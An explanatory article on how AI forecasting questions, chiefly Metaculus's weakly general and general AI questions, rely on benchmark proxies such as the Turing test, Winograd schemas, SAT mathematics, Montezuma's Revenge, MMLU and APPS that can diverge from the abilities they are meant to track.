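# How AI forecasting questions come apart from the outcomes they stand for

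## What a forecasting question measures and what its readers want to know

A forecasting question is a question about a future event, published with written rules for deciding the answer later. People answer with probabilities, such as a 30% chance that an AI system will pass some test before 2030, or a spread of probabilities over the dates on which one could pass. People who read forecasts about AI mostly want to know when machines will match human abilities across the board (artificial general intelligence, or AGI), when they will do research by themselves, and whether they will remake the economy. Nobody can simply look those things up, so question writers use checkable substitutes such as a test score, a medal, a company statement or a growth figure.

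The target outcome is what readers of a forecast want to know about, and the proxy is the checkable event or score that stands in for it. When the proxy doesn't match the target, a good forecast of the proxy can still mislead readers about the target.

### How a question works

Metaculus, an online platform founded by the physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin, hosts several of the best-known AI questions. Most of its questions ask whether something will happen by some date, when it will happen, or what value a quantity will have. Each question has resolution criteria, the written conditions under which it resolves, which Metaculus compares to a legal contract. Administrators follow the text as written whenever they can, and if the background section conflicts with the criteria, they follow the criteria. This is reasonable because if two careful forecasters understand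 the same question differently, one of them is likely to get a bad score without having done anything wrong. Administrators resolve a question as Ambiguous when the facts remain unclear, and annul it when the facts are clear but the question rested on a false assumption. Forecasters receive no score in either case.

Forecasters can revise their numbers until the question closes. Metaculus takes the median of the standing forecasts, with more weight on recent ones, and shows it as the community forecast. For a "when" question, the main figure is usually a median date, by which the community thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. These aggregates have a respectable record. On questions that resolved in 2021, the community's Brier score was 0.108. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability and what happened, so perfect forecasts score 0 and always answering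 50% scores 0.25. But it measures how well people predicted the resolutions, which is different from how well they predicted the outcomes those resolutions stood for.

The scores depend on the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of someone who believes a question has an 80% chance of resolving yes. Answering 80% earns 68 points if the question resolves yes and loses 132 if it resolves no, for an expected gain of 28. The expected gain falls to 21 if they answer 90% and to 24 if they answer 70%. Forecasters always get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, and a scoring rule with this property is called proper.

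Prediction markets use money instead. On Polymarket, traders buy tokens that pay $1 if their outcome occurs and nothing otherwise, so a price of 70 cents implies a probability of roughly 70%. Robinhood's *How event contracts work* explains the prices of the broker's similar contracts the same way. Anyone can propose a result for an ordinary Polymarket question by putting up a bond, typically $750. Others then have two hours to dispute it, and after a second dispute, holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA vote on the answer. Polymarket tells traders to read the rules before trading, because the rules, not the title, define how a question resolves.

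On either kind of site, a question can resolve only after somebody runs the test, publishes the score, makes the announcement or rules on the result. This is the resolution mechanism, and it is easy to forget when the event itself seems much more interesting.

### Why questions end up narrower than the thing people care about

Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* explain much of the narrowing. Metaculus rejects questions that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless they seem important enough to justify the work. It also recommends psychologist Philip Tetlock's Clairvoyance Test. A question passes if a clairvoyant could say definitively whether its criteria had come true. "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" does poorly on this test because nobody has settled how to tell one kind of AI goal from another. In such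 cases, Metaculus advises writing several specific questions around the theme.

Metaculus gives a non-AI example in its general FAQ. It considers "When will the United States collapse?" a poor question and the country's score in the *Freedom in the World* report for 2050 a better one. TheLatter is better in the sense that people will be able to agree on the answer, but it is about a different subject, because a country could score badly for decades without collapsing.

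AGI has the same problem, but worse, because people disagree about what the term means. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (Sempere, 2023) reports that fellow forecaster Misha Yagudin knew of at least five different operationalizations of "human-level AGI", meaning versions of the concept concrete enough to check. Sempere sees two ways of dealing with this and likes neither. If question writers leave the concept loose, forecasters will be predicting slightly different things. Pinning it down takes a lot of work and can go wrong in ways that are hard to foresee. For example, a question might ask what share of labor machines have automated. Sempere points out that a restaurant may never automate its old jobs and may instead redesign its menu and the whole business around what machines do well. Similarly, portable music players gave people a new way to hear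 music without automating concert halls.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the general problem as a trade-off between rigor and relevance in forecasting threats to humanity's survival, including AI. Questions that resolve quickly and cleanly are rigorous, but their bearing on the long-run risk is debatable. The questions that plainly matter may take decades to resolve, too late to help anyone who had to make a decision. The paper proposes a portfolio of approaches. One uses clusters of short-run indicators, each strongly correlated with the long-run outcome and only weakly with the other indicators. Another has teams of strong forecasters predict each other's judgments on questions that nobody can resolve yet, so that they get feedback in days.

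It's a sensible plan, but it depends on someone's judgment about which indicators belong in the cluster, and Karger and colleagues admit that they have no objective way to check whether the experts who nominate them are good at it. Their own diagram shows how easily a proxy can replace the target outcome unnoticed. One branch reads "AI is strong at software engineering (scores>70% on APPS dataset) by 2030", where APPS is a collection of programming problems. Strength at software engineering is the target outcome, and the APPS score is a proxy for it. In the diagram's made-up numbers, the answer moves the chance of world economic growth above 15% a year by 2045 from 10% to 45%. But a system could pass 70% on a fixed set of programming problems and be poor at the rest of a software engineer's job, in which case the 45% would be attached to the wrong event.

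The trade-off is a tendency and no more than that. A badly chosen proxy can be hard to resolve and irrelevant too.

### Construct validity

Psychologists met this problem long before forecasters did, since nobody can observe intelligence or anxiety directly. They call the unobservable quality a construct, and construct validity is the degree to which a test score supports conclusions about it. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, argued that the question of construct validity arises whenever no single criterion is fully adequate to define the quality. Their example is hunger. Hours since the last meal are easy to count, but a theorist who uses "hunger" to mean the body's need for food won't treat the count as equivalent, because it leaves out how much energy the animal has spent. Researchers therefore compare a test with several others, and its scores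 should agree with measures of the same construct but not with measures of something else. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the idea to AI. If models' scores on one mathematics test correlate no more strongly with their scores on another than with their scores on a history quiz, there is little reason to think that either mathematics test measures mathematical ability in particular.

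AI tests have a mixed record by this standard. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced tests for language models. About 78% of the articles defined the ability they set out to measure, and 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity. Forecasting questions often use such tests as proxies, and so share their flaws.

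A question about the first AI system to do something resolves only once, so its value as a proxy can't be checked with correlations, the way a psychologist can check a test by giving it to a thousand people. The case for the proxy has to rest on argument.

### The arithmetic of a proxy

The relation between a forecast and its target fits in one line of probability. Write "yes" for the proxy being met by some date and "target" for the target outcome having arrived by then:

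P(yes) = P(yes | target) × P(target) + P(yes | no target) × P(no target)

The bar "|" means "given". A question can resolve yes because the target outcome occurred and met the resolution criteria, or because something else met the criteria without the target outcome occurring.

Suppose forecasters think the target has a 0.30 chance of arriving in time. They expect the question to resolve yes with probability 0.6 if the target arrives in time and 0.1 if it doesn't. Then P(yes) = 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.25.

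A few years later, AI has improved quickly and the chance of the target has doubled to 0.60. But researchers have lost interest in the test that the question names, and it seems unlikely that anyone will run it, so P(yes | target) falls to 0.3. Now P(yes) = 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.22. The forecast has correctly fallen even though the target has become more likely, and anyone who read the chart as a measure of AI progress would conclude that progress had slowed.

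| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| P(target) | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| P(yes given target) | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| P(yes given no target) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| P(yes), the published forecast | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| P(target given yes) | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| P(target given no) | 0.16 | 0.54 |

The last two rows, calculated with Bayes' rule, show what a reader could learn once the question resolves. A yes is decent evidence in both columns that the target has arrived. A no is strong evidence in the earlier column that it hasn't, but in the later column the target is still more likely than not to have arrived despite a no. Drift is growth over time in the mismatch between a proxy and its target outcome. Here it has left a yes usable, but a no is no longer good evidence that the target hasn't arrived.

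The formula can also be solved for P(target). Given a forecast of 25%, a reader would subtract P(yes | no target) from it and divide the result by P(yes | target) − P(yes | no target). If P(yes | target) is 0.6 and P(yes | no target) is 0.1, P(target) is 30%. If P(yes | target) is 0.3 instead, P(target) is 75%. The published forecast is the same in both cases, and the platform doesn't publish the conditional probabilities. If the two conditional probabilities are equal, the division is impossible and the question carries no information about the target. For a forecast about AI, Karger and colleagues give the example of whether the Red Sox will win the World Series.

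### Why a good forecaster predicts the proxy

Scoring discourages forecasters from answering in the spirit of the question when the target and a yes resolution have different probabilities. Take a forecaster in the later column, who believes that the target has a 60% chance and a yes resolution 22%. Under Metaculus' baseline score, an answer of 22% has an expected value of about +24 points. An answer of 60% has an expected value of about −19, which is worse than the zero they would get for answering 50%. Similarly, a trader who pays 40 cents for a yes token because AGI seems close gets a token worth 22 cents on average if the rules make a yes that unlikely.

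A forecaster who wants accuracy should read the resolution criteria, consider who will run the test and when, and predict the result of that test. This is a legitimate way to forecast, because if forecasters each adjusted their answers in their own way toward the outcome the question stands for, the aggregate would mix answers to different questions and nobody could score it. It is less certain that everyone on a platform reads the criteria, so a community forecast may well include some answers to the title alone.

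Sempere raises an exception to the rule about honest reporting. Someone who forecasts whether AI will bring unimaginable wealth has a reason to report a lower probability than they believe, because a prize for a correct yes would be worth little in a world that rich.

### Four ways of parting

Proxies for AI outcomes part from their targets in roughly four ways, and a single question can suffer from more than one.

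A system can meet the proxy's criteria before it has the ability that people had in mind, in which case P(yes | no target) was higher than it looked. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick (1995) names the usual causes. A test may cover too little of the construct, or it may have "construct-irrelevant easiness", as when some people taking a reading test already know the passage. Bean and colleagues give an AI example in which exam problems written for students without calculators use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so success on them would not predict success with larger numbers. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is a play-money market on whether Metaculus' general AI question will be settled by a system that the market's creator finds it absurd to call AGI. In April 2026 the price implied a 76% chance that it will, though with only seven traders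 this is weak evidence.

A proxy can also be met too late. Messick calls the equivalent problem in testing "construct-irrelevant difficulty", as when poor readers fail a test of subject knowledge because of the reading it requires. In AI questions, this often happens because the question combines several requirements. Metaculus' question on "weakly general" AI requires one system to pass four tests, so it can't resolve positively until a system can pass the last of them, even if that test has little to do with general intelligence.

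Sometimes an AI system has the ability a question is meant to measure, but the question doesn't resolve yes because nobody runs the test or the organization that published the scores stops publishing them. Metaculus asks question writers to provide a fallback for a missing source, which helps when a data series is discontinued but does little when nobody ever organizes the contest. People can also manipulate how a question resolves. If it resolves on a company's announcement, the company can bring about a yes by announcing something, so P(yes | no target) depends on what the company chooses to announce.

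The remaining possibility is that the target outcome turns out to be two different outcomes. Cronbach and Meehl noted that when tests of a supposedly single construct fail to correlate as expected, the pattern often suggests a way to divide the construct into more meaningful parts. Until "human level" is divided in this way, "when will AI reach human level?" seems to have one answer, and the only worry is whether the proxy will capture it. After that, some of Yagudin's five operationalizations may have come true and others not, so the formula no longer has a single P(target).

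## The four tests of Metaculus's weakly general AI question

Metaculus's weakly general AI question opened on January 18, 2020, under the title *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* Its author, listed only as Anthony, hoped to narrow the wide range of dates in surveys of AI researchers. In one survey, half of the researchers gave at least even odds to "high level machine intelligence" by 2040, while a fifth didn't expect even odds until 2100 or later. The background section describes the target outcome as a machine that can reason and solve problems as generally as people do, but the resolution criteria instead describe four tests.

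The early wording survives in Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020). A single system must be able to:

- reliably pass the kind of Turing test that would earn a silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest in which judges chat by text with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of working out what pronouns refer to, such as the WinoGrande data set or another on which people score 90% or more
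- reach the 75th percentile of that year's human students (600 points in 2016) on the full mathematics section of an SAT, the American college entrance exam, from about 2015 to 2020, using only images of the exam pages
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play

The author describes all of this as "easily completable by a typical college-educated human". That is an overstatement, since most test-takers by definition score below the 75th percentile.

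The early wording also required the system's training data to contain fewer than ten SAT exams, though developers could use other mathematics problems if they were arguably distinct. The later text drops this limit.

The system must also be "unified", which means integrated enough to talk about its own work, for instance by saying how it solved an SAT problem or how far it has got in the game. The author wanted to rule out a system "cobbled together as a set of sub-systems specialized to tasks like the above".

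The question resolves when somebody demonstrates such a system, or when its developers state confidently and credibly that it can do all this. If people disagree about whether a system qualifies, the author and two AI experts of his choice decide by majority vote. The question then resolves to the date when the system and its capabilities first became public, even if the vote comes much later.

In March 2026, Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* reported a tally that Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, had shared from a post by Stefan Schubert. According to the tally, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test, GPT-3 passed the Winograd schema test and GPT-4 passed the SAT test, leaving only the Atari game. The tally is about right as a summary of what AI can do, but it's too generous as a reading of the resolution criteria.

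### Winograd schemas

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2010 as a better test of understanding than the Turing test. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, which changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" refers to the trophy. Changing "large" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase.

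People get this right because they know how objects fit inside other objects. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues recall in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) that it seemed reasonable to suppose a machine would need the same kind of knowledge. The format also blocks some shortcuts. The test uses one sentence from each pair, picked at random, so a rule like "choose the nearest noun" works half the time, no better than guessing.

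The challenge looked very hard at first. Four systems entered a contest in 2016, and the winner got 58% of the questions right, but researchers considered 90% a pass, according to Scientific American's *The Search for a New Test of Artificial Intelligence*. In May 2019, one system reached 72.5% on the standard set of 273 sentences, and another reached 90.1% that November. Both used large language models trained on huge amounts of text and then on similar problems.

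A machine had passed 90% on the original sentences two months before the Metaculus question opened. This is presumably why the criteria require a "robust version" and name WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 fill-in-the-blank problems. The best model in the WinoGrande paper scored 79.1% on it, compared with 94% for people.

Two things had weakened the original test. One was that its sentences were on the web, where developers collect training text. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) cites counts showing that RedPajama, a large public collection of training text, contains 58.2% of the original problems, and The Pile, another such collection, contains around 30%. Accuracy dropped significantly when researchers minimized this overlap.

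The other problem was dataset artefacts, accidental patterns in the sentences that give away the answer. Levesque had tried to exclude them. His rules disallow a sentence in which a racecar passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together in text and a program could match them without understanding the sentence. But the rule was difficult to enforce, and researchers later found that some of the published schemas broke it. Models also did worse when researchers swapped the two candidates' positions or chose candidates so that the wrong answer was the more natural association.

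WinoGrande's makers used an algorithm to filter out such patterns and kept the test answers private. That helped with leakage, since only about 1% of the problems in the separate validation set, which has public answers, seem to have appeared online. It's less clear that the filter solved the problem of artefacts. Gevers and colleagues rewrote the validation sentences so that the blank came at the end. People would need the same knowledge to answer, but every model did worse. Llama 2 70B fell from 78% to 70% and Gemma 2 9B from 74% to 68%, where guessing gets 50%. Memorization had little effect, so the models were probably relying on the original wording in some other way. But part of the drop may come from the scoring, which used the words after the blank for the original sentences and the words that filled the blank for the rewritten ones.

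Mollick's tally lists GPT-3 as passing this test. That seems doubtful, because its successor GPT-4 scored 87.5% on WinoGrande, just short of the 90% this test requires. Much stronger models have come out since, and at least one of them could probably pass.

Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the people who developed the challenge, conclude that solving Winograd schemas is not a surrogate for commonsense reasoning, let alone for intelligence. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in a 2011 email that the challenge would produce clever brute-force techniques and no understanding. Ed Hovy, another researcher, thought a smart graduate student could probably solve it, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system that did much better than chance. In the terms used earlier, the test had a high P(yes | no target), and some people saw this nine years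 before Metaculus adopted it.

### SAT mathematics

School exams appealed to AI researchers because they were cheap, plentiful and written for people. A machine taking an exam in its original form would have to read the questions, interpret any diagrams and link facts together, which was difficult in the late 2010s. Scientific American describes how the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence's Aristo system averaged 75% on fourth-grade science exams, but only on multiple-choice questions without diagrams. The institute's chief executive, Oren Etzioni, said that no program could get above 60% on an eighth-grade science test. The magazine also listed as a drawback that passing a standardized test doesn't necessarily imply "real" intelligence in people either.

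OpenAI reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 had scored 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics, 100 points above the mark the question gives for 2016. The criteria require the system to work from images of the pages alone, but OpenAI had supplied images only for problems that needed them. This difference no longer matters much, because general models now routinely read pages from images.

The training-data limit mattered more. Language models are trained on a large part of the public web, which includes a lot of SAT exams and practice material, and the leading developers don't publish their training data. Under the early wording, GPT-4's score would have counted only if OpenAI could show that the model had been trained on fewer than ten exams, and it had probably been trained on many more. A developer could have tried to filter the exams out, but had no commercial reason to.

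Dropping the limit therefore made it easier for the question to resolve yes without any change in AI. It also removed the part of the test most closely tied to general ability, since solving unfamiliar problems after seeing a few exams shows more of that ability than solving them after reading hundreds. The change was still sensible, because nobody outside the company could check whether a system had met the limit. But people who forecast under the early wording were forecasting a somewhat harder event, and the chart of the community forecast shows the periods before and after the change as one continuous line.

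### The Loebner silver test

Hugh Loebner, an American businessman, founded his Turing test contest in 1990. The most humanlike program each year won a small cash prize. A program that could fool half the judges in text conversation would win a silver medal and $25,000 (International Herald Tribune, 2001), but no program ever did.

In the final years of the traditional format, four judges each took part in four 25-minute rounds. In each round, a judge chatted with one program and one hidden person, and could ask about anything. The threshold for a silver medal is less certain, but *Who's there?*, an account by one of the 2014 judges, says a program had to convince three of the four judges.

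The two rules give very different results. Suppose a program imitates a human so well that the judges can only guess, so that each has a 50% chance of picking it as the human. It would have a 69% chance (11/16) of winning the medal if it had to fool at least two of the four judges, and a 31% chance (5/16) if it had to fool at least three. The Metaculus question requires a system to pass "reliably", which is hard to make sense of when even a perfect imitator couldn't pass reliably under either rule.

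The Loebner Silver Prize is a plausible test of generality because conversation can turn to any subject, so a program that holds up under long questioning needs to know a bit about most things. The blog post *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that it is the hardest of the four tests because it's the only adversarial one. A judge can keep pressing on a weak point, whereas an SAT exam doesn't adapt to the person taking it. The finals added up to 100 minutes of expert questioning, and in the blogger's experience even an unpracticed judge could usually spot a machine within two minutes. A program also has to hide some of its abilities, because instantly giving the exact population of Norway, for example, would make it seem less human.

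The entrants fell far short of this standard. Organizers chose the finalists with 20 fixed questions and no follow-ups. When asked whether it consented to having the conversation recorded, one program replied "really, tell me more" and scored zero (Martin, 2018, *AISB Loebner Prize 2018 Finalist Selection Transcripts*). The 2023 post suggests that a suitably tuned GPT-4 would probably have passed for human on these set questions but not in the finals.

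When the post appeared in May 2023, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance that a system would meet all four criteria by July 2024. The writer found it hard to imagine how this could happen, and no system met all four by then. That supports the writer's doubts about the date, but not the claim about which test was hardest, since failing any one of the four would have led to the same result.

The contest's 2018 finals were the last in its traditional format. In 2019 the British AI society that organized the prize made the contest part of a public event in Swansea, with 17 chatbots, an art exhibition and workshops for over 200 schoolchildren (AISB, 2019). Visitors knew that they were talking to machines, and there were no human competitors to compare the chatbots with. The prize then ended. The Metaculus question opened four months after the Swansea event, so it relies partly on a test that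 already had no regular organizer. Another organizer could in principle run one, because the question calls for a test "of the type" that would win the medal.

Other Metaculus questions had the same problem. *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) was about the actual medal, and it opened about two years after the last contest. Its five forecasters had a median of July 2031, and it resolved as Ambiguous in March 2025. *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* had 791 forecasters and closed with a community forecast of 60%. As of December 2024, nobody had resolved it.

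The GPT-4.5 result in Mollick's tally comes from five-minute conversations, a much easier test than the Loebner finals. Today's models may well handle 25 minutes with an expert, but this result doesn't demonstrate that they can.

### Montezuma's Revenge

In Montezuma's Revenge, a 1984 game, the player explores an underground temple, looking for keys and treasure while avoiding skulls, pits and traps. It became a standard challenge for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, guided by the game's score. Points are rare, and a program that presses buttons more or less at random almost never gets the first key, so it has nothing to learn from. A person who sees a key and a locked door knows what to do, so the game seemed to test whether a machine could apply existing knowledge to a new situation. One early reader thought the question would be far from AGI without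 this test.

The limit of 100 hours of play was supposed to rule out brute force. At 60 frames a second, 100 hours is 21.6 million frames, which was few by the standards of reinforcement learning at the time.

Specialized programs had already made great progress on the game. Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues introduced Go-Explore in 2019, a year before the Metaculus question opened. Their algorithm keeps an archive of the places it has reached, goes back to a promising one, explores at random from there and adds anything new to the archive. The original version went back by reloading a saved state of the game, which a player with a joystick can't do. Go-Explore got well past the first level, but its published runs used far more than 100 hours of play in total. It also couldn't read text or chat with a judge.

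General models had the opposite problem. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that handles text and images, on seven difficult Atari games without any practice. In Montezuma's Revenge, it correctly identified that it had to fetch the key, but it repeatedly failed to do so and scored 0. Rainbow, a specialized reinforcement learning program, scored 544 at best, and the human benchmark was 4,753. This isn't quite the test that the question describes, because the question gives a system up to 100 hours to learn. Still, the result shows that knowing what to do was no longer the main obstacle.

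Forecasters didn't expect the obstacle to last. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) sets a much tighter limit of 30 minutes, and in November 2025 its 62 forecasters estimated that AI would meet it in April 2026.

In September 2026 the investor Joey Krug ran OpenAI's Astra model through level 3 of the game, with pauses for the model to reason. This is a huge improvement on a score of zero, but Krug doubted that it met the fine print. There are at least three reasons for doubt:

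- The criteria limit the amount of "real-time play" and don't explain how to count time when the game is frozen. If only the moving game counts, a model could think for days and stay within 100 hours.
- Getting through levels doesn't by itself show that the player entered all 24 rooms.
- The system has to "learn" the game, and a model trained on the web has probably read descriptions of it, possibly including complete walkthroughs.

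A strict reader could reject the run because the criteria describe a particular way of playing. The run is still as impressive, since pausing to think arguably shows more general ability than fast reflexes do.

### Does "unified" force generality?

Before the question opened, specialized systems had already made major progress on two of the four tests. They had solved the original Winograd sentences and beaten much of Montezuma's Revenge. No system could pass all four, so the question's claim to measure general ability depends largely on its requirement that the system be "unified".

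Critics think the word "unified" is too weak to exclude a model tuned just for the tests. A developer could take an existing language model and tune it on Winograd schemas, SAT problems and the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The same weights, the numbers a neural network learns in training, would handle all the tasks, so there would be no separate subsystem for the game. The model could also talk about its answers, as language models do, but it might be no better than before at anything else. The developer could also make the 100-hour limit easier to meet by first training the model on very similar games.

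Defenders answer that the clause calls for "a single system applicable to many problems", and that one system able to do four such different things could do many others. *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), a blog post from the question's early days, takes roughly this view. It considers the four tests an easier problem than full human-level intelligence, but says a system would need "some kind of impressive general intelligence" to succeed in areas so unlike one another. One defender also points out that nobody seems to have built a tuned model, although one looks feasible.

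The critics mostly read the text correctly. The phrase about many problems is the best evidence against them, but the criteria never require a system to solve a fifth problem. The demand for explanations doesn't add much either. In 2013, the AI researcher Charles Ortiz suggested that systems should explain their answers to Winograd schemas, to guard against programs that answered correctly without common sense. The Metaculus author includes explanations only as a sign of integration and says they aren't really meant as an extra test of introspection. A fluent commentary could meet the requirement even if it had little to do with how the system reached its answer.

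The defenders have a better case on how AI actually developed. OpenAI didn't build GPT-4 to pass these four tests, but it did well on Winograd problems and SAT mathematics as part of a much wider range of abilities, as the defenders expected. If such a model eventually passes all four, that will be decent evidence of generality, and much stronger evidence than a pass by a model that somebody tuned to the tests for publicity. The question resolves to a date in either case, and nobody can tell from the date alone which of these happened.

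One trader bet against the Manifold market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* when it stood at 29%, citing the "unified system" and Montezuma's Revenge requirements.

Modern AI products make the clause harder to apply. A language model can now write and run a separate program, so it could in principle write one that plays Montezuma's Revenge. The author and his two experts would have to decide whether this is a single system using a tool or a pair of systems of the kind he wanted to exclude.

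### Why the question is still open

In late October 2026, Metaculus still listed the question as open, with about 1,800 forecasters and a median forecast of September 2027. The question doesn't close until 2200, so no deadline requires Metaculus to resolve it soon.

The lower quartile of the community forecast was September 23, 2026, so forecasters put a quarter of their probability on dates that had already passed. Some of this probably comes from people who hadn't updated their forecasts. But it also makes sense under the rules, because the question would resolve to a past date if a later ruling found that a system already known to the public had met the criteria by then.

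The question remains open mostly because nobody has documented one system passing all four tests. Somebody would have to put the system through a long Turing test with capable judges, a robust Winograd set, an SAT exam from page images and a carefully recorded game of Montezuma's Revenge, and then persuade the question's author if anyone objected. A developer could avoid this work by making a credible statement that its system qualifies, but companies have little to gain from announcing that their newest model can play Montezuma's Revenge. The lack of a resolution is therefore weak evidence that AI lacks general ability.

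An early discussion of this gap appears in the comments on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023), which called the forecast concerning. One commenter asked why anyone was still forecasting weak AGI when GPT-4 already seemed smarter than "weak" implied. Another, Erich Grunewald, replied that people were forecasting whether the question's specific resolution criteria would be met, not whether weak AGI would arrive, and pasted in the four tests.

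## Robot assembly and exam scores in Metaculus's general AI question

Metaculus opened a harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, on August 23, 2020, seven months after the weakly general one. It also requires one system to pass four tests. In late October 2026, it was still open, with about 1,900 forecasters and a median forecast of November 2030, roughly three years after the weaker question's median.

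An older wording survives in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a market that copies the question. The system must be able to:

- pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges who are trying to unmask the machine can exchange text, images and audio files with it
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, on its own from instructions written for people
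- score at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects from virology to law
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, the collection of programming problems, with one attempt at each

The author describes these as "all completable by at least some humans". For the MMLU test, as worded here, this is almost certainly false.

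The other rules, including the "unified" clause, are much like those of the weaker question. The Turing test and the robot test each require only one success.

APPS came out in May 2021, nine months after the question opened, so Metaculus must have changed at least part of the text since then. The MMLU requirement has changed too. The March 2026 copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* still requires a 90% average but no longer requires 75% in every subject.

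### MMLU after the leading developers dropped it

*From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) lists MMLU scores of 43.9% for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, 86.4% for its GPT-4 in March 2023 and 91.8% for its o1 in December 2024. Only the o1 score meets the 90% average that the Metaculus question requires.

After that, the leading developers lost interest in MMLU, since customers can't use it to pick the best model when every top model scores about 90%. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no published MMLU score for any of the frontier models in its review. The highest score it found was 90.6%, from an Indian model called Sarvam-105B. That model trails the leader by about 15 points on GPQA Diamond, a harder science test that developers still report. The review therefore documents a pass for a model well behind the frontier but not for much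 stronger models.

For MMLU alone, this is only a nuisance, because anyone with access to a model can give it the exam. *Specialized Decision Models vs. General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) did so for several frontier models as recently as October 2026. The bigger problem is that a single system has to pass every test. When a robot assembles the model Ferrari, o1's MMLU score won't count for it, and somebody will have to give the new system MMLU, which dates from 2020.

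Developers who still test general knowledge often use improved versions of MMLU. *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026), for example, uses MMLU-Pro, which has ten answer options instead of four, and MMLU-Redux, which has corrected labels. A strict administrator couldn't accept scores from either, because the question's criteria name the original MMLU.

### What a perfect answerer would score

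The original MMLU has many wrong answers in its key. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects. They estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain an error. In virology, 57 of the 100 questions did. One answer marked correct is to send the American army to West Africa to prevent outbreaks of Ebola. Many of the virology errors are on easy questions, and Gema and colleagues suspect that something went wrong when the exam's makers extracted the questions from a textbook's materials.

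Imagine someone who knows the right answer to every question. They lose the mark whenever the key is wrong. If none of the options is correct, they can only match the key by luck. They may or may not get the mark when a question is unclear or has several correct answers. This gives a range for their score:

| | Virology (100 of 166 questions) | College chemistry (all 100 questions) | Whole exam (estimate) |
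|---|---|---|---|
| Sound questions | 43 | 75 | 93.5% |
| Wrong answer in the key | 33 | 21 | 1.4% |
| No correct option | 4 | 2 | 0.6% |
| Several correct options | 4 | 0 | 1.5% |
| Unclear question or options | 16 | 2 | 2.9% |
| Perfect answerer, worst case | 43 | 75 | 93.5% |
| Perfect answerer, best case | 63 | 77 | 98.0% |

The best case assumes no lucky guesses on questions without a correct option. Even with four lucky guesses, the virology score would be 67%, well below the 75% needed to pass. In college chemistry, a perfect answerer would be guaranteed exactly 75%, just enough to pass.

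The virology figure comes from a sample, so the other 66 questions could just possibly be much better. A perfect answerer could reach 75% on all 166 only if the answer key were wrong on no more than 8 of those 66, and it was wrong on a third of the questions checked. The experts also disagreed about some of the virology questions. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.67. But many of their corrections would have to be mistaken for a perfect answerer to reach 75%.

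In line with this arithmetic, ten leading models scored between 55% and 60% on virology when marked with the original answer key, and between 86% and 93% on the sound questions alone.

Under the older wording, a system that knew virology would have failed, but a system could still have met the threshold by memorizing the exam's wrong answers. The exam is on the web, and Gema and colleagues found that in law and formal logic, models did at least as well on faulty questions as on sound ones, which they take as possible evidence of memorization. Metaculus's separate question about the highest MMLU score excludes models trained specifically on MMLU data, but the general AI question has no such rule.

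The 90% average doesn't have this problem, since a perfect answerer would score at least 93.5%, so dropping the every-subject threshold was a good repair. But anyone who read the older text strictly had a reason unrelated to AI progress to forecast a very late date, and the repair removed that reason.

### The programming problems

The APPS criterion is harder to judge because there are few relevant scores. The test set contains 3,000 interview-level problems, according to *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (2021), and a program has to pass all of a problem's test cases to count as a solution. The best published result seems to be 77.5%, from a system described in *AI-for-Science Low-code Platform with Bayesian Adversarial Multi-Agent Framework* (2026). The system coordinated several copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, which scored 43.5% by itself.

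Current models are far better programmers than GPT-4o and could probably score above 90% on APPS, unless faults in the test prevent it. But leading developers now report results on other programming tests, such as SWE-bench Verified, which uses problems from real software projects. APPS is now used mainly in academic work on training and prompting methods, such as *MAS-OPD* (2026).

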